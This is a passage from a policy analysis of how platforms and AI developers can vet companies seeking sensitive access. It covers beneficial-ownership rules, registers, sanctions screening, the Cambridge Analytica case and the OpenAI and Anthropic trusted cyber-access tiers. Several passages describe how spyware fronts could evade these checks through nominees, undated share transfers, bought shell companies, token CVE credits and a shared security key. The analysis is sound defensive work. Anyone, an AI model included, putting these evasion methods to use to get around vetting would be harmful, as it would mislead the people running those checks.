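4. Check the company and its owners against sanctions lists.
5. Rate the risk, which determines how thorough the other steps must be.
6. Watch for payments that don't fit the stated business.

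If the risk is low, the bank may postpone verifying identities for up to 60 days. If the risk is high, the bank must investigate further, for instance by checking the source of the money, and must update its information about the customer every year instead of every five years. The bank also examines a customer more closely if the customer's owner holds prominent public office.

A bank that can't complete the checks must turn the customer away. If it has tried everything and still can't find an owner, it must record that and identify the senior managers instead, but under the regulation they explicitly don't count as beneficial owners. So a company that names its chief executive because its ownership is complicated hasn't identified its beneficial owner. Google's certification terms could likewise require it to reject applicants whose checks it can't complete, which would stop a front from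 using up the four-week deadline with slow replies.

The bank also has to verify the owners from identity documents or other reliable sources, and can't rely on an official ownership register alone. It must still consult the register, and if the register doesn't match what it finds, it normally has 14 days to report the discrepancy to the register.

### Following ownership through a chain

In the EU, anyone who owns 25% or more of a company, directly or indirectly, is a beneficial owner. The UK's threshold is *more than* 25%. If four founders each owned a quarter of the shares, all four would count in the EU, but none would meet the UK's threshold for shareholdings.

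Indirect ownership takes some arithmetic. Suppose a person owns 60% of company A, and company A owns 40% of the applicant. Multiplying the two gives the person's economic share:

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24%

A person who owns 60% of company A, which owns 40% of the applicant, decides how company A votes and so controls its whole 40% vote in the applicant. Multiplying the two stakes gives only 24%, just below the 25% threshold, so an assessor who relied on that figure alone would leave the person out. The EU regulation therefore does not multiply the stakes when ownership and control occur at different levels of a chain. Anyone who controls a company that directly holds at least 25% of the applicant is a beneficial owner, and so is anyone who holds at least 25% of a company that controls the applicant. Control through shares means holding 50% plus one.

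| The person's holdings | Result of multiplying | Beneficial owner under the EU rules? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of A, which owns 40% of the applicant | 24% | Yes, by controlling A |
| 30% of B, which owns 60% of the applicant | 18% | Yes, because B controls the applicant |
| 60% each of C and D, which each own 20% of the applicant | 24% | Yes, because C and D together hold 40% |
| 40% of E, which owns 40% of the applicant | 16% | Not through shares alone |

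Multiplying ownership percentages is even more misleading when the chain is longer. If a person owns 51% of a company, which owns 51% of a second, and so on through four companies, that person is entitled to less than 7% of the last company's profits but controls all four.

A beneficial owner may not control the applicant. In the first example, the other shareholders have 60% of the votes and could outvote the person if they all voted together. But if holders of only 70% of the shares vote at a meeting, company A's 40% is a majority of the votes cast. An assessor would therefore want to know who the other shareholders are and whether they usually vote.

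Multiplying the stakes along each ownership chain still matters when someone has separate small holdings, because the results are added together. Someone with 15% through one chain and 12% through another has 27% and counts as a beneficial owner. JD Supra's *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* describes this method as a significant change, so companies may well have to name owners they didn't have to name before.

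An adversary can also stay below any threshold by spreading shares among friends. *FATF recommendation 24*, by the ownership transparency campaign group Open Ownership, warns that a 25% threshold can leave many relevant owners undisclosed. The EU can lower the threshold to 15% or less for risky kinds of company, but the European Commission has until July 2029 to assess which kinds need it. A platform operator could already ask applicants to name every shareholder with 10% or more. No company can have more than ten such shareholders, so most honest start-ups could answer from their shareholder list in an afternoon.

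### Control without shares

The EU regulation requires banks to look for other forms of control alongside shareholdings, even if they have already found a majority owner. This matters because a spyware vendor can control a front company without owning any of it.

The simplest way to hide who owns or controls a company is to use a nominee, someone who holds shares or a directorship on another person's instructions. Nominees are legal in many places, and the rules mainly require disclosure. FATF added definitions of nominees, and of the people who instruct them, to its standards in 2022. Under the EU regulation, nominees must tell the company who instructs them, and the company must pass this on to the register and to its bank. A vendor that wants to stay hidden will tell its nominee not to disclose this. It might also keep a share transfer form that the nominee has signed but not dated, which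 lets it take the company back at any time and won't appear in any register. An assessor has a better chance of finding the arrangement by asking the supposed owner where the money for the shares came from and what the product does.

In a trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of others. If a trust owns part of an applicant, EU rules treat the trustees, the person who set up the trust, any protector who supervises the trustees, and usually the beneficiaries as people who own or control the applicant. The UK's company register shows less. According to a UK Government (2026) letter to a parliamentary committee, a company must report a trust's beneficiary only if that person has significant influence or control over the trust. Most UK trusts have to give their beneficiaries' names to the tax authority. So the company register might show only a solicitor acting as trustee, while the family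 or vendor behind the trust is recorded elsewhere.

Loans can give as much power as shares. For example, a founder might own all of a start-up that has €50,000 in the bank and owes €2 million to a company in Dubai, repayable on demand. The lender can bankrupt the start-up by demanding repayment, so the founder will probably do as it asks. On paper she is the only owner, and she may sincerely believe she is independent.

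A spyware vendor may prefer a contract to owning the company, because it may want only the data. If the vendor runs the server that receives the assistant's screenshots, it has that data even if the founder owns every share, owes nobody anything and makes every business decision herself. A bank mostly cares who can take money out of a company, but a platform operator needs to know who can read what the agent collects. The operator should therefore ask who runs the servers, who can change the code, who supplies most of the revenue and who can demand repayment, none of which appears on an ownership chart.

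### What a platform operator can look up

The records an operator can use to check an applicant's answers depend heavily on the country. Most of the information about a company's owners comes from the company itself, and officials often check less of it than one might assume.

| Source | Who can consult it in December 2026 | What someone checks | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
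| UK company register | Anyone | That directors and individual controllers are who they claim to be | That those people really control the company |
| EU ownership registers | Depends on the country, but often only people with a "legitimate interest" | Banks report entries that conflict with their own findings | The original declaration |
| US federal ownership reports | Public authorities, but not platform operators | Nothing for companies formed in the US, which no longer report | Whatever the applicant tells the operator |

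#### United Kingdom

The UK has the most useful register for a platform operator. Its registrar, Companies House, publishes the names of each company's directors and "people with significant control". According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), these include people with over 25% of the shares or votes, people who can appoint or remove directors, and people who otherwise influence key decisions.

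Since 18 November 2025, UK company directors and controllers have had to verify their identity. A new company's directors must do so before it can register, and its controllers within 14 days afterwards. *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) reports that, a year later, the registrar had verified over 12 million appointments, around 90% of live companies had complied, and the checks had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) puts compliance more exactly at 88.1% on 11 November, with another 11.4% of companies on a route to compliance or enforcement.

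*Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that only 42% of controllers had verified their identity by the end of June, compared with 55% of directors. An assessor can't yet rely on the register to flag those who haven't, because Companies House plans to add such notes later.

There is another gap when a company controls the applicant. If that company is also on the UK register, the applicant's entry will usually name the company, and the assessor has to look it up to find the person behind it. An officer of the controlling company will eventually have to verify their identity too, but Mishcon de Reya's *Companies House reform timing of compulsory ID verification confirmed* noted that this requirement would start later than the others, and Companies House did not list it among those in force in November 2026.

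The registrar verifies the named controller's identity, but not whether that person controls the company. A retired accountant paid to hold all of a front's shares could pass with his own passport, just as a hired director could pass Google's checks. He might also verify through an authorised corporate service provider, perhaps the same agent that set up the front, and tests have found some formation agents lax about asking for proof of identity. The new checks make stolen and invented identities harder to use, but do much less to stop real people from lending their names. They also give an assessor a real person to interview, and the accountant now has more to lose by lying.

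#### European Union

EU registers were briefly much more open than they are now. A 2018 law required every member state to let the public see who owned companies. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck this down as a disproportionate interference with privacy and data protection. According to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026), at least eight countries suspended public access immediately, and fourteen formally kept it, though users often had to pay, identify themselves or download records one at a time.

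The replacement, a 2024 directive, gives access to anyone who can show a legitimate interest. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to adopt the detailed rules, and in September the Commission sent formal letters to 18 that had not reported doing so. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, found that only Austria had since brought a new access system into force, and found no new step in eleven of the others. Estonia is restricting access instead. Its e-Business Register announced in *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026* that only authorised users would be able to see ownership data.

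It isn't clear that Google or an Android certifier would qualify. The directive presumes a legitimate interest for several groups, including journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering. The closest fit for a platform is a person or company that is "likely to enter into a transaction with a legal entity" (in the text reproduced by Lawplayer) and wants to keep the transaction free of money laundering, terrorist financing or the crimes that produce the money. A certifier that charges a fee would seem to be entering into a transaction, but Google's case is weaker because it must provide access free of charge.

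The purpose of the EU's access rules is also an awkward fit for certifiers. A certifier worried about scammers has a plausible argument, because fraud is one of the crimes covered. A certifier worried about an intelligence service reading a journalist's messages would find it harder to show a connection to money laundering. RUSI's *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that Britain and its allies should treat ownership transparency as a national security capability. The EU's rules don't yet treat it that way.

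Even a successful request could use up more than half of the four weeks that an Android assessor has, because Austria has 12 working days to decide. An assessor could avoid the wait by asking the applicant for a recent extract from its register entry. The EU regulation requires banks to collect such an extract, or other proof of registration, from new corporate customers. The assessor would still have to confirm that the extract was genuine, and it would contain only what the company had declared.

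Checking ownership registers in neighbouring countries can also help. In 2018, Transparency International's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register to show that the Czech prime minister was the beneficiary of a large agricultural company. The owner of a front company may likewise have disclosed their ownership in one country while hiding it in another.

These arrangements could change again. Chambers' *Act II before the CJEU* (2026) reports that a Luxembourg court referred new questions about the 2024 directive to the Court of Justice on 29 May 2026. Eight days earlier, the Court of Justice had ruled on Italian trust mandates, under which a trustee manages assets for someone else. eucrim's *ECJ* reports that the judges found access based on legitimate interest compatible with privacy rights, so the basic approach seems fairly safe.

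#### United States and offshore territories

The United States began collecting ownership reports in 2024 but has since largely stopped. An interim rule in March 2025 exempted companies formed in the US, and a final rule made this permanent in August 2026. The Treasury will also delete what US persons had already reported, according to its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the US must still report, and they don't have to name owners who are US persons.

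The exemption depends on where the company was formed, so it applies even if the owner lives abroad. A foreign spyware vendor that registers a branch in Delaware may have to report its owners, but one that forms a new Delaware company does not. The reports were never public, so platform operators weren't using them, but now they have no prospect of doing so. For many American applicants, they will have to work from shareholder lists, investment agreements and bank letters that the applicant supplies.

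Several British overseas territories have moved slightly towards openness. In UK Parliament's *British Virgin Islands* (2026), a written answer of 30 November, a minister welcomed access based on legitimate interest in the British Virgin Islands, Anguilla and the Turks and Caicos Islands, and improvements to the fees for a similar scheme in Cayman. She also said hostile states can exploit opaque companies there. An applicant with a parent company in one of these territories isn't necessarily hiding anything, since investment funds routinely use these places. Still, an assessor could reasonably ask such an applicant for more documents than they would ask of a company whose owners are visible in London.

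### Checking sanctions lists

Once an operator knows the owners' names, it can compare them with governments' sanctions lists. The EU regulation requires banks to check whether people under sanctions control the customer or together own more than 50% of it. A customer would fail the ownership test if two such people owned 26% each. In the worked chain, the applicant could pass that test even if the person with 60% of company A were under sanctions, and the bank would have to judge whether 40% of the votes amounted to control.

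Most of the practical difficulty in screening owners is matching their names. Russian, Arabic and Chinese names have several spellings in Latin letters, and a loose search for a common name returns many innocent people. A date of birth is usually enough to tell whether a match is the right person, so operators have to collect owners' dates of birth to screen them properly.

Screening results also depend on when the search is run. Sara Hamou, the Intellexa manager linked to a Discover-Tech shareholder, was on the US list for less than two of Discover-Tech's six years as an approved advertiser, so a search for her name would have found nothing at the start or end of that period. Banks have to repeat the check whenever the authorities add someone, and an operator could do the same cheaply with software.

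### Ownership rules for AI services

AI developers have started to set their own ownership rules. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on use in certain countries, including China, to companies controlled from those countries, wherever they operate. The ban now covers any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Anthropic had found that barred companies were using its services through subsidiaries abroad. It argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their staff might prefer.

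At the time, OpenAI's products were also unavailable within China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). That restriction is based on location, so a developer can easily enforce it by checking internet addresses and billing details, but a Chinese company could satisfy it by opening an office in Singapore. An ownership rule also covers the Singapore office, but the developer has to find out who owns it.

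The rules give different results on the same facts. In the next table's example, a person again owns 60% of company A, which owns 40% of the applicant. For the sanctions rule, the person is under sanctions. For the last two rules, company A is headquartered in China and the applicant operates in Singapore.

| Rule | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU anti-money-laundering rules | 25% or more, or control | The person is a beneficial owner |
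| EU sanctions screening by banks | More than 50%, or control | Caught only if a 40% vote gives control |
| Anthropic | Control from an unsupported region, including through ownership above 50% | Caught only if company A's 40% gives control |
| OpenAI's restriction in 2025 | Location | Not caught |

Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to calculate indirect ownership. If a Chinese company owned 60% of a Singapore company that owned 60% of the applicant, multiplying the two stakes would give 36%, even though the Chinese company would control both. The rule's broader wording about control should cover this case, and Anthropic would be sensible to read it that way.

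The announcement doesn't describe how Anthropic verifies ownership. A subsidiary of a well-known company is easy to identify from public accounts, and many lawful businesses will leave once the terms exclude them. But a front company can pass the 50% ownership test on paper if a hired nominee holds its shares. The rule still gives Anthropic clear grounds to close the account if it later learns who really owns the company.

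Google has less freedom to copy this for Android, because under the Digital Markets Act it would be hard to justify excluding whole countries as a way to protect the system's integrity.

### What banks have that platforms lack

Banks carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks because the law requires them, supervisors can demand to see the files, and a bank that admits the wrong customer risks a fine. No comparable authority supervises how well a platform operator traces an applicant's owners. In the EU, Google's legal and commercial incentives give it little reason to be accurate. The legal incentives arguably favour admitting applicants, because the Commission can penalise Google for wrongly refusing a developer, while nobody has a clear duty to penalise it for admitting a front company. Its commercial incentive is to refuse competitors.

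Banks also see payments. If a supposedly independent start-up receives €80,000 from the same Dubai company on the first of every month, its bank can see who is funding it and ask why. A platform operator can request bank statements, but the applicant chooses which account to show. A reputable bank's acceptance of the applicant offers some reassurance, but the bank was looking for money laundering, and a front company with invoices, tax payments and a payroll could satisfy it.

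Platform operators have technical evidence that most banks never see. They can inspect an applicant's code, the keys that sign its apps, the servers those apps contact and the automatic reports they send, such as crash logs. Suppose two applicants deny any connection, but one has signed a test version of its app with the other's private key. Developers keep such keys secret, so the two are almost certainly connected. A shared server address is much weaker evidence, as in the case of Pulse Advertise, and shared code is often weaker still, since developers copy from the same public libraries.

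This evidence is best at connecting an applicant to something the operator already knows, such as a banned account or a spyware sample. It can't identify the owner of a front whose code and servers are all new, and it can't reveal a loan. Ownership documents can show a tidy structure even while the code sends data to an undisclosed company, so an operator should compare them with the technical evidence. If the application names one company as the developer but the app's data goes to another, the second company belongs on the ownership chart, or at least needs an explanation.

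Google could probably learn a lot about an applicant from the applicant's advertising, email and payment accounts, but it may not be free to use all of that data, because EU law restricts how it combines personal data from different services. Asking applicants for specific permission would be safer than searching their accounts without it.

### Privacy and refusal by nationality

Tracing owners means collecting sensitive information about people who may never have dealt with the platform. The EU regulation requires banks to record each beneficial owner's full name, date and place of birth, home address, nationality and identity document number. An investor with 25% of a small app company might reasonably question why Google needs her home address.

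In the case that closed the public registers, one claimant argued that publication could expose wealthy owners to kidnapping. Transparency International EU, which campaigns for open registers, calls this overstated, arguing that the registers don't show anyone's net worth or a company's assets and that owners can usually give a work address. It also says there is no evidence that disclosure causes privacy problems. That claim is stronger than its argument needs, and a few people, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner, clearly have reason to fear publication.

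A platform operator wouldn't have to publish anything, so most of the kidnapping argument doesn't apply. The more immediate objection is that Google competes with the applicants. It could learn a good deal about a rival's finances and plans from a list of its investors, lenders and main customers. An independent certifier could hold the documents instead, share only names and dates of birth for comparison with banned accounts, and delete home addresses after checking them. This would reduce the harm from a leak, but it would also leave investigators with less information if the company later turned out to be a front.

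Reviewers who collect applicants' nationalities may be tempted to refuse people because of them. Anthropic's argument about legal compulsion concerns companies that a foreign state can give orders to. It doesn't apply in the same way to a Chinese engineer who has lived in Berlin for ten years and owns her company outright. She may have left China to avoid the government that the rule is meant to guard against.

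Nationality is also a poor way to identify spyware companies. An operator that refused Chinese, Russian and Iranian applicants would have admitted nearly all the companies behind the known cases, which include Italian, Israeli and Czech ones. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 20 are fronts. Of the 100 applicants from a distrusted country, five are fronts, three times the rate among the rest. Refusing all 100 would turn away 95 honest companies and still leave 15 fronts among the other 900.

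Banking rules offer a better approach. The EU regulation requires banks to scrutinize politicians more closely, but its preamble says that refusing people merely for being politicians is contrary to its "letter and spirit". It also requires regulators to write guidance on the customers most affected by de-risking, the banks' habit of dropping whole groups because individual checks cost too much. A platform operator could likewise ask applicants with a connection to a high-risk country more questions about who can give the company orders and where its data goes, then decide based on the answers.

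## Checking what the applicant will do with the access

A genuine company can name its owners truthfully and still lie about why it wants access. It can also tell the truth and change its plans later. In 2014, a quiz app on Facebook collected data on tens of millions of people for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The app's developer was a Cambridge academic using his own name, so checks on identity and ownership would have found nothing wrong.

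### What Facebook checked before the Cambridge Analytica affair

Aleksandr Kogan launched the app, best known as "thisisyourdigitallife", in November 2013. At the time, Facebook let apps ask users for data about their friends as well as themselves. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that Facebook generally gave developers such data without vetting them, requiring only that they tick a box accepting its rules.

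Kogan told Facebook that the results were for "academic research", according to the *Joint investigation of Facebook, Inc. by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2019). Facebook also required a link to a privacy policy. Its software twice detected that the link was broken, and each time the app had a new one within a day. But nobody at Facebook read the policy, and the company told the Canadian investigators that reviewing every app's policy would be "too costly". Britain's data protection regulator found that Facebook had also done nothing to verify the promise of academic use, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

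Facebook did make one good decision. On 30 April 2014 it announced that most apps would lose access to friends' data, and that it would review any request for more than basic information. Kogan applied a week later for a long list of data that included users' messages, religion and political views. Facebook refused the next day because the app didn't use the data to improve anything for its users. The reviewer only had to judge whether a personality quiz needed the data, not whether Kogan was honest.

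The refusal didn't affect the access Kogan already had. Existing apps had a year to adapt, so the quiz kept receiving friends' data until May 2015. According to Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, written for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), this made Kogan "an appealing partner" for Cambridge Analytica. Three weeks after the refusal, he set up a company for the commercial project. On 4 June, the company agreed with Cambridge Analytica's affiliate, SCL Elections, to score Facebook users' personalities and match them to US voter records. Kogan then converted his laboratory's existing app for this work.

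The project recruited people through paid surveys that summer. Half of them initially refused to share their Facebook data, so the project added a promise that it would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The app still took each user's Facebook ID, which leads to their profile. It collected data from 250,000 to 270,000 users in the United States and from 50 to 65 million of their friends. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt by the time of the FTC's account and never contested it, but the Canadian report, which draws on Facebook's submissions, describes much the same events.

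Facebook had another chance to intervene on 26 July 2014, when Kogan edited the app's description to remove a statement that he wouldn't use the data commercially. An automatic alert for such edits would have taken very little effort. Facebook didn't disable the app until December 2015, after the Guardian reported on Cambridge Analytica. Kogan and SCL Elections certified that they had deleted the data, but the FTC found that others still had copies of it or models built from it.

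When an operator refuses a request, it should review the access the applicant already holds. It should also treat a change of purpose as a new application. Both precautions are easy to take and would have helped against Kogan, who used an old app for a new client.

Facebook's test of need is also practical on a large scale. From April 2014 to April 2018, its reviewers handled 590,827 requests, about 400 a day, and refused just over half of them outright. The figures don't show how many of the refused developers were dishonest, or how many of the 263,347 requests that Facebook approved in full came from dishonest ones. The test is weaker for AI agents, because an assistant that can operate any app could plausibly need almost everything on the screen, whereas a quiz has little use for private messages.

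The affair is still costing Facebook's owner, Meta. Digital Journal's *Judge orders Meta to pay $25 bn to New Mexico* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the payment a couple of months after Meta agreed to pay 48 other states $18 billion over claims that included Cambridge Analytica. The New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about privacy, according to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026). An American platform can therefore pay heavily for misleading users about how it protects their data, even if no regulator supervises its vetting.

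Canadian courts are considering the vetting more directly. The Federal Court of Appeal held that Facebook could trust developers to keep to their contracts, "but only to a point", as quoted in Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court*. The Supreme Court of Canada heard Facebook's appeal on 19 March 2026 and reserved its decision, according to its docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*.

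### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

AI developers have a similar problem with models that can find and exploit security flaws. A company testing its own network and a criminal attacking someone else's may type the same request. Developers therefore restrict some capabilities to people they have vetted, through trusted access programmes.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added tiers for people willing to do more to show that they were security professionals, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The first organisations named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) included Bank of America, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, which are too well known to be mistaken for front companies. Vetting became harder as the programme opened to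 lesser-known applicants.

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products. It has had its two present tiers since 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. The model refuses fewer requests in both tiers. Only organisations can apply for Red, and OpenAI's strongest models refuse fewer requests only in that tier. Access to one model, GPT-6 Cyber, also requires separate approval.

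Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present at sign-in. OpenAI first gave existing members until 1 September 2026 to get one, then extended the deadline to 1 October. It accepts only keys whose secret can't be copied to another device, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count.

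The key makes an account harder to pass on than a password alone, because the member has to hand over a physical object. But this is a small obstacle to a determined seller. OpenAI requires two sign-in methods, so he could mail one key to the buyer and keep the other. The key also can't show what the member wants the model for.

Any employee of an organisation can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. After OpenAI approves the organisation, its administrators choose which staff or projects get access. The company therefore vouches for its employees, but if it is a front, its administrator is either complicit or deceived. OpenAI's instructions describe no way for an outsider to vouch for the company.

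OpenAI publishes detailed account requirements, including two models of security key that it won't accept, but is much less specific about purpose. It says it considers identity, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more broadly, but gives no thresholds. Its support staff can't tell a refused individual which checks led to the refusal. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the form for organisations, acknowledges that these measures won't prevent all misuse. The participation terms cover the applicant's answers and attestations, so a false answer should give OpenAI a straightforward reason to end access.

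Even the identity check has had a technical problem. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their holders to reapply. It accepts blame for the error but doesn't say how many accounts were affected or what went wrong.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began by giving its most capable model to a smaller group of selected organisations through Project Glasswing in April 2026, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It also ran a separate verification scheme with a single level of access. Since 6 October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers for its newer models.

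| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access |
| Organisations only | Daybreak Red | Red Team Access, up to 75 users; Specialized Access, up to 25 |
| Individual's identity | Government ID and a security key | Government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie |
| Evidence of purpose | Planned work, with no published standard | Planned work, plus published lists of evidence for Red Team Access |
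| Target for a decision | None given | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized |
| Who adds staff | The organisation's administrators | The same, but the two higher tiers admit only members of the team named in the application |

Anthropic's published lists are the most detailed model here for testing an applicant's stated purpose. A security testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs one strong credential in its own name. This can be a recognised accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with none of these must instead have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

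Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The rule makes sense for platform operators too, because a front company controls its own website but can't easily edit an accreditation body's list of members.

However, like Android's eligibility conditions, these credentials mostly prove competence. A spyware vendor that finds flaws in phones for a living could report a minor one in a front company's name and earn a CVE credit. It could get around the one-year rule by buying a company that somebody registered long ago and never used. Anthropic says matching a list doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers can ask further questions, but it hasn't published what would make them suspicious.

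Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access, which covers testing of systems such as power grids. An intelligence agency may know things about an applicant's backers that aren't in any public register, so this review could be the best defence against a state-linked front. However, European applicants might reasonably object to a foreign government examining their business.

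#### Published and unpublished criteria

Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which helps both honest applicants and front companies. OpenAI says nothing about its checks, which makes it harder for a front company to learn from a refusal, but also harder for an honest researcher to find and correct a mistake.

Google can't copy OpenAI's approach for Android, because the EU requires transparent criteria for the restricted features. It could still publish what evidence applicants must provide without disclosing every way it checks that evidence. For instance, it could say that applicants must name everyone who receives users' data, but not which banned accounts it compares those names with.

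Both programmes also have an easier task than Android's assessors, because they mainly admit people who will use the model for their own organisation's work, while an Android assistant will take instructions from the public. OpenAI bars approved users from extending Daybreak access to their customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for services to customers and doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly.

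An AI developer can also examine what approved users ask its model to do, and Anthropic normally requires those users to let it retain that data. Google cannot similarly see what happens on an assistant developer's server, so it has more reason to test an applicant's purpose before approving access.

### Six tests of purpose

An operator can combine several tests. The costs below are rough estimates of staff time for a small company's assistant, not measurements.

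| Test | Cost to the operator | What a front needs | Honest applicants it may shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific use case | An hour | A coherent plan | Companies still experimenting |
| Evidence of past work | Two hours | A real record, perhaps a bought one | New companies; people whose work was confidential |
| References | Half a day | A cooperative client or former employer | Companies without customers |
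| A working product | A day | A real assistant | Companies that can't build it without the interface |
| Code and data-flow review | One to two weeks | An app and servers that behave during the test | Companies that can't share a supplier's code |
| Interview or site visit | Two hours, or two days with travel | Staff who understand the product | Home-based companies; people who interview badly |

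An applicant can use a language model to invent a convincing use case in a minute. A stated use case is useful mainly because it commits the applicant to facts that someone can check. Kogan told Facebook that he wanted to learn about "people's well-being, personality traits, and other psychological constructs", which could justify collecting almost any data. A more useful answer would name the apps the assistant will open, the data that leaves the phone, who receives it, how long they keep it and who pays for the service.

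Past work is harder to invent, but an adversary could buy a translation app with three years of good reviews and apply under its name. The assessor should therefore ask whether the people who did the work are still at the company. For a new company, the founders' earlier jobs are often better evidence than the company's own history, though checking them takes longer.

References are useful only if the assessor finds the contact details independently. If the application gives a client's mobile number, the assessor should instead ring the switchboard listed on the client's official website. The client should be able to say what it bought and whom it dealt with. This check catches invented clients, but not a front company that has another front vouch for it. A group like the Czech companies linked to Intellexa would have had several businesses that could vouch for each other.

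A working product shows that an applicant can build what it describes, and lets the assessor check whether each feature needs the data it requests. But it is weak evidence of honesty, and requiring one could exclude honest developers, who can't demonstrate screen automation until they have access to it. An operator could prevent this by lending every applicant a test phone with the interface and invented accounts.

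The assessor can use the same phone to review data flows. The assessor has the assistant run typical errands, records where it sends data, and compares the destinations with those listed in the application. Most of the traffic will be encrypted, so the developer has to help the assessor read it. The assessor must also confirm that the public version matches the one tested. The assessor can also plant a new email address in an invented user's inbox. If a stranger later writes to that address, someone has leaked or misused the data.

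That trick could catch a careless scammer, but probably not a spyware vendor that singles out a few targets, as Discover-Tech did. A review of the phone also can't show whether the developer's server forwards data to someone else. An assessor can ask to inspect the server, but the company can change its configuration after the inspection.

In an interview, the assessor can ask an engineer to share a screen and trace a single request through the system. Someone reading from a script will struggle when the assessor asks why the company chose a particular supplier or what broke last week. Interviewing the founder and the engineer separately is better still, because an invented history is hard to keep consistent. But interviews can miss a front whose engineers sincerely believe they work for an ordinary start-up. A site visit adds little if the company is four people working from home.

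More tests don't necessarily stop many more fronts. Suppose three tests would each stop half of them. If the results were independent, only one front in eight would pass all three. But a vendor that can afford a good product can usually afford good engineers for the interview, and if the same fronts pass every test, half of all fronts still get in. Honest applicants tend to fail for unrelated reasons, such as a confidential client or an awkward interview. If each test wrongly stops 5% of them and those failures are independent, three tests stop about 14% of honest applicants.

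An operator should choose tests that are hard to pass for different reasons. For example, calling a founder's former employer complements a data-flow review well. A polished use case adds little to the evidence from a polished website, since one competent writer could produce both.

### A two-month-old company applies for screen automation

This example uses an invented company in Lisbon, registered on 1 March 2027. It applies on 3 May, two days after Android's certification programme must open, and should have a decision by 31 May. Its assistant orders groceries and repeat prescriptions for older people who find apps difficult. The company's two founders each own half of it and have passed their identity checks. It has four employees, 60 trial users on a version that works through supermarkets' websites, and a €400,000 loan from an investment company in Cyprus.

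Under Anthropic's conditions for small testing firms, this company would be ten months too young. An Android assessor shouldn't refuse it for that reason alone, because new companies are among those the EU decision is supposed to help. But its age means the assessor has to get most of the evidence elsewhere.

The applicant requests access to "any app the user chooses". In the first week, the assessor asks which apps the assistant needs at launch, and the founders name four supermarkets and two pharmacies. They say that screenshots go to the developer of the AI model and that both companies delete them within 24 hours. The assessor also asks who owns the Cypriot lender and when it can demand repayment.

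One founder says she spent five years at a supermarket's delivery business. The assessor rings the supermarket's switchboard, and its personnel department confirms this. The other founder ran the trial at a day centre for pensioners. The assessor calls the centre's manager on the number listed on the city council's website. The manager says members use the assistant every week and complain mostly about its accent.

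In the second week, the data-flow review finds that when the assistant crashes, it sends a screenshot to a company not named in the application. The engineer explains on a video call that a crash-reporting library does this by default, and shows the assessor the setting. The founders remove the library. A second test finds no traffic to that company.

This doesn't prove whether the applicant is honest, since an honest developer could overlook such a default and a front company could use the same excuse. The assessor learns more by checking whether the explanation matches the library's public documentation and whether the data stops flowing after the change. The table shows how different answers would affect the decision.

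| Question | Supports approval | Supports limited approval | Supports refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which apps does it need? | All six fit the service | Six fit, but it wants others for features it hasn't built | It gives a false reason for wanting email and messages |
| Who is behind the loan? | A named investor with no power over the company or its data | A named investor who can demand early repayment | The company won't say, or names someone who denies it |
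| Why did screenshots go elsewhere? | A documented default, now removed | A documented default, disabled while the company replaces the library | The company denies it, or the new version sends them to another hidden recipient |
| Do the references hold up? | Both confirm the founders' accounts | Only one is reachable | One is invented, or secretly works for the lender |

Suppose the lender's owner turns out to be a retired retailer with no access to the servers, and the loan runs for five years. Every answer supports approval, except that the founders still want access to any app. The sensible decision is to approve the six apps for six months and have the company apply again for more. Anthropic does something similar when it gives an applicant a lower tier while reviewing a request for a higher one.

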